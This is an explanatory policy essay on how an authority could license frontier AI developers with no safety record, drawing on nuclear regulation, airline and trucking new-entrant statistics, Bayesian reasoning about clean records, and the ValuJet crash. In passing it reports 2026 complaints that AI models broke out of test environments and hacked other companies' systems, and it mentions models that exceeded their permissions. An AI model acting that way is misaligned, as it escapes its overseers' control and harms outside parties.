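# Licensing New and Fast-Growing AI Developers That Have No Safety Record

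## What makes a developer without a safety record hard to license?

Regulators that license nuclear plants, airlines and banks judge applicants partly by their past conduct. A regulator licensing artificial intelligence (AI) developers would meet applicants with hardly any past. A one-year-old laboratory, for example, might have founders who held senior posts at larger AI companies, several billion dollars from investors, and enough computing power to train a model at or near the highest level of capability of the day, which would make it a frontier AI developer. If it has released no product and run no large training job, nobody outside the firm has seen how it handles a failed safety test, a security breach, or a launch date that arrives before the safety team has finished, so the regulator has no misconduct and almost no good conduct to judge it by.

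### What a licence would add

A licence is permission that a firm must obtain before it begins an activity. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it, or later withdraw it. Registration, disclosure rules and after-the-fact audits do not let the authority stop a firm from starting. To register, a firm tells the authority that it exists and what it does, and may then carry on. Under a disclosure rule, it must also publish or hand over information. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In an after-the-fact audit, an outside examiner reviews a firm that is already at work. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers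 from 2028, and a firm that grows into the category later will have 90 days to hire its auditor, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

As far as published law and proposals show at the start of December 2026, there is no general licensing regime for frontier AI. In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to charter AI companies like national banks is still a framework without a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

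*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and detailed discussion of licensing AI developers. The white paper had 24 contributors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributing did not imply endorsing every claim. It bases its case for regulation on three features of frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and copies or imitations spread fast. It proposes safety standards and reporting duties first. Because penalties apply only after a firm has broken the rules, it also considers requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. It considers licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warns that for the models of 2023 the burden could exceed the risk.

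Anderljung and colleagues observed in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. Much of the difficulty of licensing a year-old laboratory depends on that choice. If the government licenses the activity, inspectors can examine the model and the plan for its release, and the firm's age matters less. If it licenses the entity, they have to judge the firm itself. The conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for a development licence already concern how the firm operates: security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They wanted the government to limit the burden of such conditions on new entrants (firms that have recently begun the regulated activity or seek to begin it), with subsidies if necessary. They did not explain how an inspector could tell whether a new entrant would keep up these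 practices.

### Why the firm matters as well as the model

Many of the hazards depend on decisions that product tests cannot detect. Testing a finished model measures how it performs the tasks it is given. It does not show whether the developer protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) during training, or whether engineers with doubts felt able to speak. It also cannot show what managers will do when a user later discovers a dangerous ability that everyone missed. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, described the science of AI evaluation as still in its infancy and thought many models would probably reveal new capabilities and weaknesses even after careful testing.

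Some harm also happens before there is a finished product to test. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems. The outcome of such an episode depends on how the developer set up the test, who was watching, and how quickly they stopped it.

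Regulators look for both safety culture and organisational capability in a firm. Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety in its daily decisions. Organisational capability means the structures, people, skills, money and procedures that an organisation needs to control its hazards. A firm can have one without the other. For example, a laboratory with conscientious researchers may have nobody who knows how to run an emergency response, and a rich laboratory may hire an excellent security team and then overrule it.

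The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other civil uses of radioactive material, has tried to define the first of these. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) describes a commitment shared by leaders and staff to "emphasize safety over competing goals". The NRC drew on assessments of incidents at power plants, at fuel facilities and in medical and industrial work, and concluded that weak safety culture had been an underlying cause of these incidents or had made them worse. Managers had failed to oversee changes to a process, staff had felt pressure to keep up production, and people had communicated badly. At one nuclear plant, security officers had slept in the "ready room" while on shift.

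These cases make the mechanism believable. They are less helpful for deciding whom to license, because the investigators started from places where something had already gone wrong, and the NRC gave no count of plants that had the same weaknesses but no incident. The NRC did extend its safety culture expectations to licence applicants, but it did so in a policy statement, which it could not enforce. One commenter objected that a policy statement was "largely inadequate" for setting performance standards.

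Capability is easier to write into a licence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does so in condition 36 of its site licences, which requires the holder to keep enough money and people for safe operation and to control any change in its organisation that may affect safety. ONR's *LC 36* sets out how inspectors check this. The licensee draws up a "nuclear baseline", which lists the posts and skills that safety requires, and must justify the organisation's size and structure instead of assuming that the present one is right. Inspectors confirm that the people in those posts can realistically do the work. A licensee that uses contractors must be an "intelligent customer", which means it understands the work it buys well enough to specify, supervise and judge it. Inspectors also watch for indirect signs that money for safety is running short, such as unfunded improvements, persistent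 vacancies or late maintenance.

An inspector could examine most of this at a year-old laboratory. It is harder to establish whether the head of security could actually stop a launch, and an organisation chart is not enough to show it.

### Two mistakes

An authority deciding on the laboratory can mistakenly refuse a firm that would have operated safely or admit one that will not. Anderljung and colleagues weighed a similar pair of risks, stifling innovation and moving too slowly. Smith worried that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies, while loopholes or an incompetent agency could leave critical gaps. After a wrongful refusal, the founders lose their investment, and the public loses a competitor and whatever the firm would have made, possibly including safety research. A wrongful admission may lead to a serious accident.

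Let *p* be the probability that the applicant is unsafe, *H* the expected harm if an unsafe firm operates, and *B* the benefit lost if the authority turns away a safe one. Admitting the applicant has an expected loss of *pH* and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so admission is better only when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* equals *B*, the authority can admit a firm that is only slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe. If *H* is 99 times *B*, it should refuse any firm with more than a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe.

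The figures are invented, and real values of *H* and *B* for frontier AI would be very uncertain, but the formula shows why a safety record matters. Years of operation give the authority reason to raise or lower *p* for a particular firm. For a new firm, the authority has to keep *p* close to the typical value for new firms, so it may assign similar values to two laboratories of very different quality.

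The authority also learns far more readily from licensing an unsafe firm than from refusing a safe one. The unsafe firm may well cause incidents that can be investigated, whereas refusing a safe firm leaves no evidence of a mistake, and its founders cannot prove that they would have behaved well. If the authority corrects only the errors it can see, it is likely to become more inclined to refuse licences, at least until applicants or politicians object.

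### The circularity of entry

A safety record is a firm's history of accidents, lesser incidents, violations and corrections while doing the regulated activity. A new developer can't build that record without a licence, because it may not carry out the activity without one. If the law made a record a strict condition, only firms that had started before the law took effect could ever qualify. That would give established developers a permanent advantage, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted the designers of any regime to work actively against such effects.

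How hard it is to license a developer without a safety record depends on what the licence covers. Smith listed three stages at which a government could require a licence, which are assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it. If only deployment needed a licence, a new developer could train its first model freely and then show the authority some months of conduct, including its incident register, its security arrangements and its response to its own test results. But it would already have run some of the risks by then, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers routinely use unreleased models inside the company and try them out on paid testers. A licence for training lets the authority examine the developer before those risks arise, but with less evidence to go on.

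Older industries let an applicant build up some evidence of safety by doing something short of the full activity. In the United States, people may fly experimental aircraft under a special certificate with restrictions, which Anderljung and colleagues cited as a precedent for licensing AI development. ONR expects a company that plans a new nuclear plant to start using its system for controlling organisational change early enough for "a period of demonstrated effectiveness", typically before the decision on the site licence. This evidence is limited. A company can show that it reviews its own reorganisations carefully before it has a reactor, but the regulator still has to predict how its managers will behave when the reactor is running and they have electricity to sell.

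### New firms and fast-growing firms

A firm that is growing very fast has a record, but other people made it, at a smaller scale and with other products. If a developer doubles its staff every six months and nobody leaves, the original staff make up one sixteenth of the workforce after two years. A clean record over those two years is mostly evidence about a much smaller company that worked on weaker models than the one the developer now wants to train.

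A new firm has no safety record, so the authority needs other evidence. A fast-growing firm's record can mislead because it looks like the evidence the authority wants, even though parts of it may no longer apply. The authority has to work out which parts still do, and it may need some power over the growth itself. At nuclear licensees, inspectors from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) look for the cumulative effect of several changes made at once, and for "salami slicing", in which a licensee carries out one large change as a series of small proposals. ONR can also order a licensee to halt a change to its structure or resources, and the licensee may not resume without consent. A comparable power over an AI developer might let an authority delay an expansion until the firm's controls had caught up.

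In AI, the two categories overlap. An established developer about to train a far more capable model has a safety record only with weaker models. Anderljung and colleagues listed avoiding large jumps in capability between generations as an example of a stricter standard for frontier models. A ten-year-old company that makes such a jump may resemble a new developer more than its age suggests.

### Why nuclear power and aviation are useful comparisons

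Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have faced these decisions for decades. They approve organisations as well as machines, in fields where severe accidents are rare but can kill many people. They have repeatedly dealt with first-time licensees, which are organisations licensed for an activity they have never carried out as a licence holder. These cases allow a comparison between what the regulator demanded at the start and what the firm later did.

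The main difference between licensing nuclear operators and licensing AI developers is pace. In May 2025 President Trump directed the NRC to speed up by capping its licensing decisions on new reactors at 18 months, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The laboratory in the example is less than 18 months old. Once licensed, a nuclear operator runs much the same reactor for decades, whereas Anderljung and colleagues noted that AI developers commonly reproduce or improve on each other's new results within one or two years. By their account, Google DeepMind had developed a language model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Smith thought that speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. If an authority took 18 months to assess the laboratory, it could end up ruling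 on a firm that had since replaced its model and most of its staff. An authority that kept up with the technology would have a few months to judge how the firm behaves under pressure.

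## Are new entrants less safe, and how much does a clean record prove?

An authority that knows little about a new firm has to start from how new firms usually perform. Nobody has those figures for AI developers. Airlines and trucking firms are better documented, because the United States removed most economic controls on both industries between 1978 and 1983 and many new companies then entered. The evidence is mixed. New airlines had more minor safety problems on average than established ones, but a minority of firms accounted for most of them, and serious accidents were too rare to show whether new airlines were less safe.

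### New airlines in the early 1990s

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal programmes, made the most direct comparison. Its report *Aviation Safety* (1996) covers 262 airlines that flew scheduled domestic services from January 1990 to December 1994. GAO treated an airline as new during its first five years of operation, and 79 met that definition.

GAO compared new and established airlines on three kinds of event. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety, such as an engine malfunction or a collapsed landing gear. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies and inspects airlines, takes an enforcement action in response to an apparent violation of its rules. For every 100,000 departures, new airlines had 0.60 accidents, 8.1 incidents and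 14.8 enforcement actions, compared with 0.36, 5.4 and 7.3 for established airlines.

GAO also separated airlines with large aircraft from commuter airlines, which generally fly aircraft with 30 seats or fewer. The table gives GAO's rates per 100,000 departures, as reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997).

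| Airlines | Departures | Accidents | Incidents | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, large aircraft | 295,637 | 1.35 | 11.50 | 64.27 |
| Established, large aircraft | 33,539,748 | 0.30 | 5.13 | 7.78 |
| New, commuter | 1,866,002 | 0.48 | 7.61 | 6.97 |
| Established, commuter | 16,943,588 | 0.46 | 5.80 | 6.21 |

About a third of the overall difference in accidents between new and established airlines arises because commuter airlines, which had more accidents per flight, made 86 per cent of the new airlines' departures but only a third of the established airlines'. If the new airlines had matched the accident rates of established airlines of the same type, they would have had between nine and ten accidents. They had 13, and at those rates chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six.

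Nearly all the excess was among new airlines with large aircraft. They had four accidents, compared with about one expected at the established airlines' rate. Two of the four happened to airlines in their fourth year, which together made fewer than 15,000 flights. New and established commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate.

The incident figures are more reliable because there were more incidents. New airlines had 176, but would have had about 123 at the rates of established airlines of the same type. The enforcement figures are harder to interpret because inspectors who visit more often will find more violations. FAA inspected new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often as their established counterparts, once every 20 departures compared with once every 66. It inspected new and established commuter airlines about equally often, and their enforcement rates were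 close.

New airlines also varied widely around these averages. Of the 79 new airlines, 69 had no accident in the five years, 41 had no incident and 33 had no enforcement action. Ten of the 29 new airlines with large aircraft accounted for 74 per cent of that group's enforcement actions. Among new airlines that had any incident, incident rates ranged from 2.8 to 666.7 per 100,000 departures, but the airline with the highest rate had one incident in only 150 flights.

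GAO warned that rates based on few departures can vary widely and may not predict how an airline will perform later. It also noted that airlines may under-report incidents and that FAA field offices differed in how readily they began enforcement. GAO concluded that FAA should target its inspections better, and said its own figures did not justify calling new airlines unsafe.

### The studies of airline deregulation

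Economists had argued in the 1980s about the same question for airlines that started after the 1978 deregulation. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, reported the most alarming result. They found that from 1979 to 1986 the new jet airlines as a group had twelve times the risk of death per flight of the established trunk airlines, a difference they reported as statistically significant. Their measure weighted each fatal accident by the proportion of passengers killed.

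*Fear of Flying* (Rose 1991), a review of the economic research on airline safety, reports that only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and that each of the three had a single fatal accident. A passenger's risk of death on each flight was high, at one in 870,000, because the 19 airlines together had made few flights.

Kanafani and Keeler (1989) found no such gap. They compared 25 new entrants with 20 established airlines from 1982 to 1985 on maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near mid-air collisions and accidents. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reports that they could not establish that the new entrants were worse on any of these measures. There was weak evidence that the new entrants spent relatively more on maintenance. Rose thought the accident result might partly reflect the enormous variation among the 25 new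 entrants.

Evans (1989), whose work Rose also reviewed, found that new entrants in a sample of 105 airlines had roughly half the accident rate of established airlines after he adjusted for other differences. He suggested that regulators might have watched new airlines more closely.

The studies disagree largely because they counted different things. Studies of all accidents, most of which kill nobody, generally found no significant difference between new and established airlines, while studies of fatal accidents tended to find one. Oster and Zorn (1989) found both results in the same airlines. Newer jet airlines did not differ significantly from the trunk airlines on five of six safety measures, but they had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for the trunk airlines. Rose describes most of the entrants' rates as clustered at zero, with a few extreme cases raising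 the rate for the group.

The studies also disagreed about which airlines were new. World Airlines, which had two accidents in 1981–85, counts as a new entrant in the research on fatal accidents, although it had flown charters before deregulation. Kanafani and Keeler included Braniff and Continental, two old airlines that had come back from bankruptcy. When the whole group has had only a few crashes, reclassifying one or two such airlines can change the result.

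Later data did not settle whether new airlines are less safe. For 1991–95, Savage calculated that new jet airlines had 50 per cent more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones but fewer pilot deviations. He called this a quick analysis and said a more careful study should follow. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) observed that fatal crashes are so rare that even a very uneven split between airlines is unlikely to be statistically significant. In a presentation published by Northwestern University (2012), Oster still found the effect of new entrants difficult to assess because the numbers were small, though he thought it was not large.

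### New trucking firms

Trucks crash far more often than airliners, and there are thousands of trucking firms, so small samples should be less of a problem. Corsi and Fanara studied government safety reviews from 1986 to 1988 and found that firms with about three years' experience or less had significantly higher crash rates and complied less well with safety rules. They called the improvement with age a "safety learning curve".

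Ten years later the Volpe Center, a government research centre, repeated the work with more data and got a different result on crashes. *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998) found that the oldest firms usually had the lowest crash rate, but that the rate did not fall steadily with age. According to the Federal Highway Administration's summary, firms one to three years old had 0.76 crashes per million vehicle miles, firms five to six years old had 0.82, and firms older than eight years had 0.67.

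Violations fell steeply with a firm's age. Firms in their first year had 129 violations of the most serious class of safety-management rules per 1,000 drivers, while firms older than eight years had about three.

The Volpe Center suspected that inaccurate dates had made the crash results less clear. It had measured each firm's age from its federal registration, but some firms, particularly builders and retailers that carried their own goods, had run trucks for years before they registered. This can only be part of the explanation, because the same inaccurate ages produced a very clear pattern for violations. Firms may learn to satisfy inspectors faster than they learn to avoid crashes, or crashes may depend more on roads and traffic that no firm controls.

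Later work mostly supports the original finding. *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program* (Cantor, Corsi and Grimm, 2017) found that firms that had entered before the government began a probationary programme for new carriers performed significantly better on safety. FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse* reported that new entrants' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6 per cent in 2017 to 7.4 per cent in 2022.

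New firms' share of crashes is a poor measure of their risk when the number of new firms is also changing. Monthly registrations doubled between 2019 and 2021, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*, and firms with a single vehicle accounted for most of the increase. Moses and Savage found that the largest trucking firms crashed about half as often as the smallest, according to a research summary from Northwestern University. Most new firms are small, so a comparison that ignores size can mistake the effects of being small for the effects of being new. To account for this, the regulator's analysts compared recent graduates of the probationary programme with established carriers that had similar fleets, and the graduates still did worse.

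### Why new firms might do worse

If new entrants are less safe, a regulator needs to know why, as well as by how much. Training and closer supervision should help if the cause is inexperience. If the cause is rapid growth, the regulator might limit growth.

There is some evidence that inexperience makes airlines less safe. Oster and Zorn attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures at newer airlines to pilot error, compared with 0.16 at the trunk airlines. In her earlier research on 35 airlines, Rose found that more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, other things being equal.

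But inexperience alone does not explain GAO's figures, because it should make a firm's first year its worst. New airlines had 5.4 incidents per 100,000 departures in their first year, about the same as established airlines. The rate doubled to 10.8 in the third year and fell back to 5.5 in the fifth.

Rapid growth fits this pattern better. FAA officials had no firm explanation when GAO showed them the figures, but they suggested that fleets had expanded faster than the airlines could absorb the growth, train staff and maintain the aircraft. By 1996 the best-known example was ValuJet, which had grown from two aircraft to 47 in about two years. An earlier GAO review found that many of the airlines FAA had selected for in-depth inspection had recently expanded their routes or fleets, contracted out much of their maintenance and training, or had financial trouble. This evidence is only suggestive,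 because GAO did not test whether the fastest-growing airlines had the most incidents.

There is stronger statistical evidence that a shortage of money makes airlines less safe. Rose found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 5 per cent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 per cent lower. The effect was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist at the largest. Savage gives a theoretical reason, which is that the owners of a company close to bankruptcy save money immediately by cutting spending on safety and will not bear the full cost of a crash. He also cautions that three quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have had fewer accidents just because they bought safer jets sooner.

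A new company with little capital may buy old equipment, which can fail more often even under careful management. The airline studies do not separate this effect well. Kanafani and Keeler found weak evidence that new airlines spent more on maintenance, which could mean that the airlines were careful or that their aircraft needed more repairs.

The last explanation is survivor bias, which arises here when less safe firms close. Suppose that 96 firms enter an industry and their incident rates never change. Half have five incidents a year and half have 15, so the average is 10. If half of the remaining less safe firms close each year, three of them are left in the fifth year beside the 48 safer ones, and the average has fallen to 5.6. An analyst who compared firms by age would see a learning curve although no firm had learned anything.

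Something similar happened among airlines. Air Florida, whose 1982 crash in Washington started much of the worry about new entrants, left the market, as did People Express and New York Air. Southwest, which Kanafani and Keeler had classed as a new entrant, survived, and by the 1990s Savage counted it among the established airlines he compared with the next generation of entrants.

Researchers can check for survivor bias by measuring whether the same firm improves as it ages. When Rose allowed for each airline's own average accident rate, the already weak effect of experience on total accidents vanished. Firms leaving the industry can't explain why incidents rose between the first and third years in GAO's data, but their exit may explain some of the later fall. For a licensing authority, exit also means that an established firm has survived a selection process that a new firm has not yet gone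 through, even if the established firm learned nothing from it.

### What years without an accident can prove

Most new airlines had clean records, and the authority has to decide how much weight to give a clean record. A shortcut called the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on an event's probability, which is the highest probability still reasonably consistent with having seen no events. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

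In GAO's data, new airlines with large aircraft had no accidents in their first year of operation. They made 27,030 departures in that first year, so the upper bound on their accident rate is about 11 per 100,000 departures, some 37 times the established airlines' rate of 0.30. Showing that their rate was no worse than 0.30 would have taken about a million departures without an accident. Together, the new airlines in that class made fewer than 300,000 departures in the whole five years.

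The bound is even looser if each year counts as one trial. Ten years without a serious accident are consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 26 per cent (the shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers of trials, gives 30). A firm would need about 150 clean years to show that its risk was below 2 per cent a year.

The rule of three gives only the worst plausible case. An authority would rather know how likely the firm is to be safe. Bayes' rule gives this by combining an initial probability that the firm is safe with the chance of seeing the evidence if it is safe and if it is unsafe. Suppose half of all applicants are safe, and that a safe firm has a serious accident in 2 per cent of years and an unsafe firm in 10 per cent.

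A safe firm gets through two years without an accident with probability 0.98² = 0.960, and an unsafe firm with probability 0.90² = 0.810. As the two kinds of firm are equally common at the start, the probability that a firm with two clean years is safe is

0.960 / (0.960 + 0.810) = 0.54.

Each clean year is weak evidence that a firm is safe, because most unsafe firms also have no accident in most years. Two clean years raise the probability that the firm is safe from 50 per cent to 54. A safe firm has a 0.817 chance of ten clean years and an unsafe firm has a 0.349 chance, so ten clean years raise the probability to 70 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 35 clean years.

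An authority learns much more from an accident than from a clean record. If a firm has an accident in its first year, the probability that it is safe falls from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. An authority that waited for accidents would therefore learn something useful about a firm mainly after harm had occurred.

### Counting precursors

A precursor is a minor event or failure that could have led to a serious accident and that happens often enough to be counted. Suppose that safe firms average two precursors a year and unsafe firms six, and that these events occur independently at a steady average rate. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events when the average is *m* is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!.

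A firm has two precursors in its first year. That has a probability of 0.271 for a safe firm and 0.045 for an unsafe one, so with the same even starting point the probability that the firm is safe is

0.271 / (0.271 + 0.045) = 0.86.

The authority has learned more from one year of precursors than from ten years without an accident. With four precursors instead of two, the probability that the firm is safe would drop to 40 per cent before anybody had been hurt.

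The commuter airlines GAO studied are a rough real example. Their incident counts could distinguish new airlines from established ones, but their accident counts could not. The new airlines had nine accidents. At the established airlines' rate, they would have had between eight and nine. They also had 142 incidents, compared with about 108 at the established rate.

The method works only if the events the authority counts predict accidents. In trucking, violations fell steeply as firms aged but crash rates did not, so an authority that used violations in place of precursors would have overestimated how much safer the older firms were. Before relying on a type of event, the authority needs evidence that firms with many such events go on to have more accidents.

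A count of precursors is also useful only if firms report honestly. If unsafe firms report only a third of their precursors, they will report two a year on average, just as safe firms do, and the count can't distinguish them. If they report only one in six, an empty register is evidence that a firm is unsafe. A safe firm that reports everything would have no precursors to report in 14 per cent of years, while an unsafe firm would report none in 37 per cent. A firm with an empty register would then have only a 27 per cent chance of being safe. Airline data may show a milder form of this problem. New airlines had fewer reported near mid-air collisions than established ones in Kanafani and Keeler's data, but Rose noted that they might only have reported fewer.

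A safe firm that grows will also look unsafe unless the authority divides its count of precursors by its amount of activity. If the firm has two precursors a year and triples its operations, it should expect six, even though it is just as safe. Airlines have a natural unit of activity, the departure. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and counting per training run, per employee or per user could rank the same two companies differently.

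Growth can also make a firm less safe. Suppose the authority is 86 per cent confident that the firm is safe after one year, and the firm then doubles in size. If doubling has a 30 per cent chance of turning a safe firm into an unsafe one, the probability that the firm is safe falls to 60 per cent, and the authority loses most of the confidence it gained in that first year.

### A new AI laboratory and a slightly older one

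Using the accident rates assumed above, a one-year-old laboratory that has had no serious accident has a 52 per cent probability of being safe, and a five-year-old laboratory with the same record has a 60 per cent probability. Under the earlier rule for weighing the two possible mistakes, the authority should admit the younger laboratory only if the harm from an unsafe firm is less than 1.09 times the benefit from a safe one, and the older laboratory only if it is less than 1.53 times. If the harm could be ten or a hundred times the benefit, the authority should admit neither, so the four additional years without a serious accident do not change the decision.

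Even that comparison overstates the evidence for the older laboratory's safety, because it treats five years as five similar trials, although its early models were weaker. The 2026 episodes in which models broke out of test environments involved established developers.

The older laboratory may still have an advantage in its record of minor events. If it kept an honest register of security lapses, failed safety tests and models that exceeded their permissions, an authority could see how often things went wrong and what managers did afterwards. A new laboratory can start such a register in its first week, and one year of complete records might be more useful than five years in which an older company disclosed nothing. The authority would first have to find out how many such events a well-run laboratory normally has, since the rates of two and six a year are only assumptions.

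The airline evidence does not justify refusing a license to an applicant for newness alone. New airlines had about 50% more incidents than established ones, but more than half of the new airlines had none. Their incident rate was highest in the third year, after the period when a regulator would naturally be most alert. GAO recommended that FAA watch new airlines closely throughout their early years and inspect most heavily those whose rates of safety problems began to rise.

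## How did the FAA oversee ValuJet, a new airline growing very fast?

ValuJet Airlines, a low-fare carrier based in Atlanta, received much of the attention that GAO thought new airlines should have. FAA inspected the airline's maintenance about 11 times a week on average, became worried about its accidents and incidents, and stopped its expansion ten weeks before a ValuJet aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board. The fullest account is *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

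### From two aircraft to 52

The FAA certified ValuJet on 21 October 1993. The airline began flying five days later with two DC-9 jets and eight daily flights between Atlanta and three Florida cities. By March 1994 it had 10 aircraft and 70 daily flights, and by December, 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights. It had 48 DC-9s in 1995, and 52 aircraft in all by the time of the crash.

A new senior vice president of operations joined ValuJet in June 1994, expecting a company that ran smoothly. He told investigators that he found maintenance records in poor shape and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". Early in 1995 he warned the company's president that putting new aircraft into service had strained the system, and they agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year. This was a loose limit, since ValuJet had 22 aircraft and could still almost double its fleet in a year. NTSB's figures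 imply that the airline added about 26 aircraft in 1995, so it seems to have exceeded even that limit.

ValuJet also contracted out much of its maintenance. Its own mechanics did routine checks in Atlanta and at Dulles airport near Washington, but they had neither the equipment nor the authority for heavy maintenance, the long, detailed inspections an aircraft needs less often. The airline had contracts with 21 maintenance firms, three of which did heavy maintenance. One of the three, SabreTech in Miami, relied on temporary workers. There, 587 people logged hours on three ValuJet aircraft from February 1996 onwards, and three quarters of them came from labour contractors. About a third of the contract workers held a mechanic's licence, compared with two thirds of SabreTech's own employees on the job. The rules required a licence only for those directly in charge of the work.

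### The crash

On 11 May 1996 ValuJet flight 592 left Miami for Atlanta with five boxes of chemical oxygen generators in its forward cargo hold. These canisters make oxygen for passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that also gives off intense heat. Mechanics at SabreTech, a maintenance company, had removed them from ValuJet's MD-80 jets. The instructions required a safety cap on every unused generator. Neither company obtained any caps, but mechanics still signed work cards stating that they had finished the job. Someone left the boxes in the shipping area without telling the staff there what was in them. A stock clerk who wanted to tidy the area packed them for return to ValuJet, with a shipping ticket that described the generators as empty.

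At least one generator went off sometime between loading and the takeoff run. Lopez, covering the accident report for FlightGlobal, explained that the crew cannot reach a class D hold like this one to fight a fire, and that its only fire protection is a restricted supply of air. Restricting the air was useless against a fire fed by oxygen from the generators. The heat most likely destroyed the flight controls, and the aircraft hit the Everglades about ten minutes after takeoff, killing 105 passengers and five crew.

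### Why 1,471 inspections gave so little control

In the two and a half years between ValuJet's certification and the crash, the FAA recorded 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline. The FAA's Atlanta office, which supervised ValuJet, carried out 646 of them, and other offices did the rest. The FAA assigned each airline a principal maintenance inspector, who was responsible for overseeing its maintenance as a whole. None of ValuJet's principal maintenance inspectors completed an inspection of its contractor SabreTech during that period. The inspector who held the post at the time of the crash began one in January 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor.

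Despite the large total, inspectors rarely looked at some parts of the airline. In a later review of the records for 1994 and 1995, FAA headquarters counted six inspections of ValuJet's manuals and procedures, five of its shops and facilities, and none of its programme for inspecting aircraft structures. When a national team examined the airline, it made 35 findings about manuals, procedures, shops and facilities. FAA also targeted its inspections poorly at other airlines. GAO found no clear difference in inspection rates between airlines with many incidents and violations and those with few.

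Outsourcing made the gaps harder to close. The manager of FAA's Atlanta office testified that at a traditional airline an inspector could walk across the street to watch the training or read the records, but ValuJet's contractors were all over the country. An FAA inspector in Miami visited SabreTech, one of the contractors, every week to ten days, but he was also responsible for 30 other certificate holders. FAA's inspection database did not reliably link a contractor's faults to the airlines whose aircraft it serviced, so the FAA inspectors assigned to ValuJet might never have seen what he found. An authority that licensed AI developers could miss problems in the same way if a developer rented its computing centres and outsourced its security.

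The FAA also had too few inspectors on ValuJet. When the principal maintenance inspector said he was worried about handling the airline's growth, the Atlanta manager asked his superiors for more inspectors of every kind. They refused because a staffing model indicated that his office needed no more staff and might even have too many in some areas. The manager testified that the model did not allow for a fast-growing airline. If a fleet more than doubles in a year, a staffing level that was right in January would be less than half of what the office needed by December. Atlanta moved inspectors to ValuJet from other airlines, which then received less supervision.

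ValuJet's growth took up the time of the FAA inspectors who were supposed to evaluate it. From about August 1995, the airline was training some 40 pilots a month, and the FAA had to test them. The principal operations inspector, who oversaw flying and pilot training, had one assistant, who spent almost all his time on flight checks. The principal inspector testified that he "had no right to step in and request that they be slowed" because ValuJet was meeting every requirement.

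### The warnings before the crash

The FAA's regional office inspected ValuJet in October 1994 because it was new and growing fast. The team made nine findings about maintenance, and ValuJet answered each within about five weeks. A national inspection, whose report was dated 31 October 1995, produced 58 findings, 43 of them about airworthiness. Eight of the 43 were breaches of federal regulations. In 16 others, ValuJet had not followed its own procedures, and in the remaining 19 it lacked a system to make sure it complied. ValuJet replied in December and resolved all but two findings by the FAA's deadline.

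This way of following up worked better for small faults than for large ones. One finding was that some forms had no form numbers, which a clerk could easily fix. But a missing system for ensuring compliance may mean that the company has too few experienced managers, and a satisfactory written reply does not solve that problem. Neither inspection team visited SabreTech or the other contractors that did heavy maintenance.

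The strongest warning came from the aircraft maintenance division at FAA headquarters, which reviewed ValuJet's record after two accidents, an engine failure in June 1995 and a hard landing in January 1996. Its summary, dated 14 February 1996, listed 46 violations since 1993, 20 of them still open. Its first recommendation was that the FAA consider recertifying the airline immediately, which would have required ValuJet to show again that it qualified for its certificate.

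The Atlanta office did not see this report until after the crash, though a headquarters staff member had passed on some of its concerns. The head of the division said he had personally delivered a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had known nothing about it. James Burnett, a former NTSB chairman, complained to the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the FAA spent heavily on looking for red flags and then failed to recognize them.

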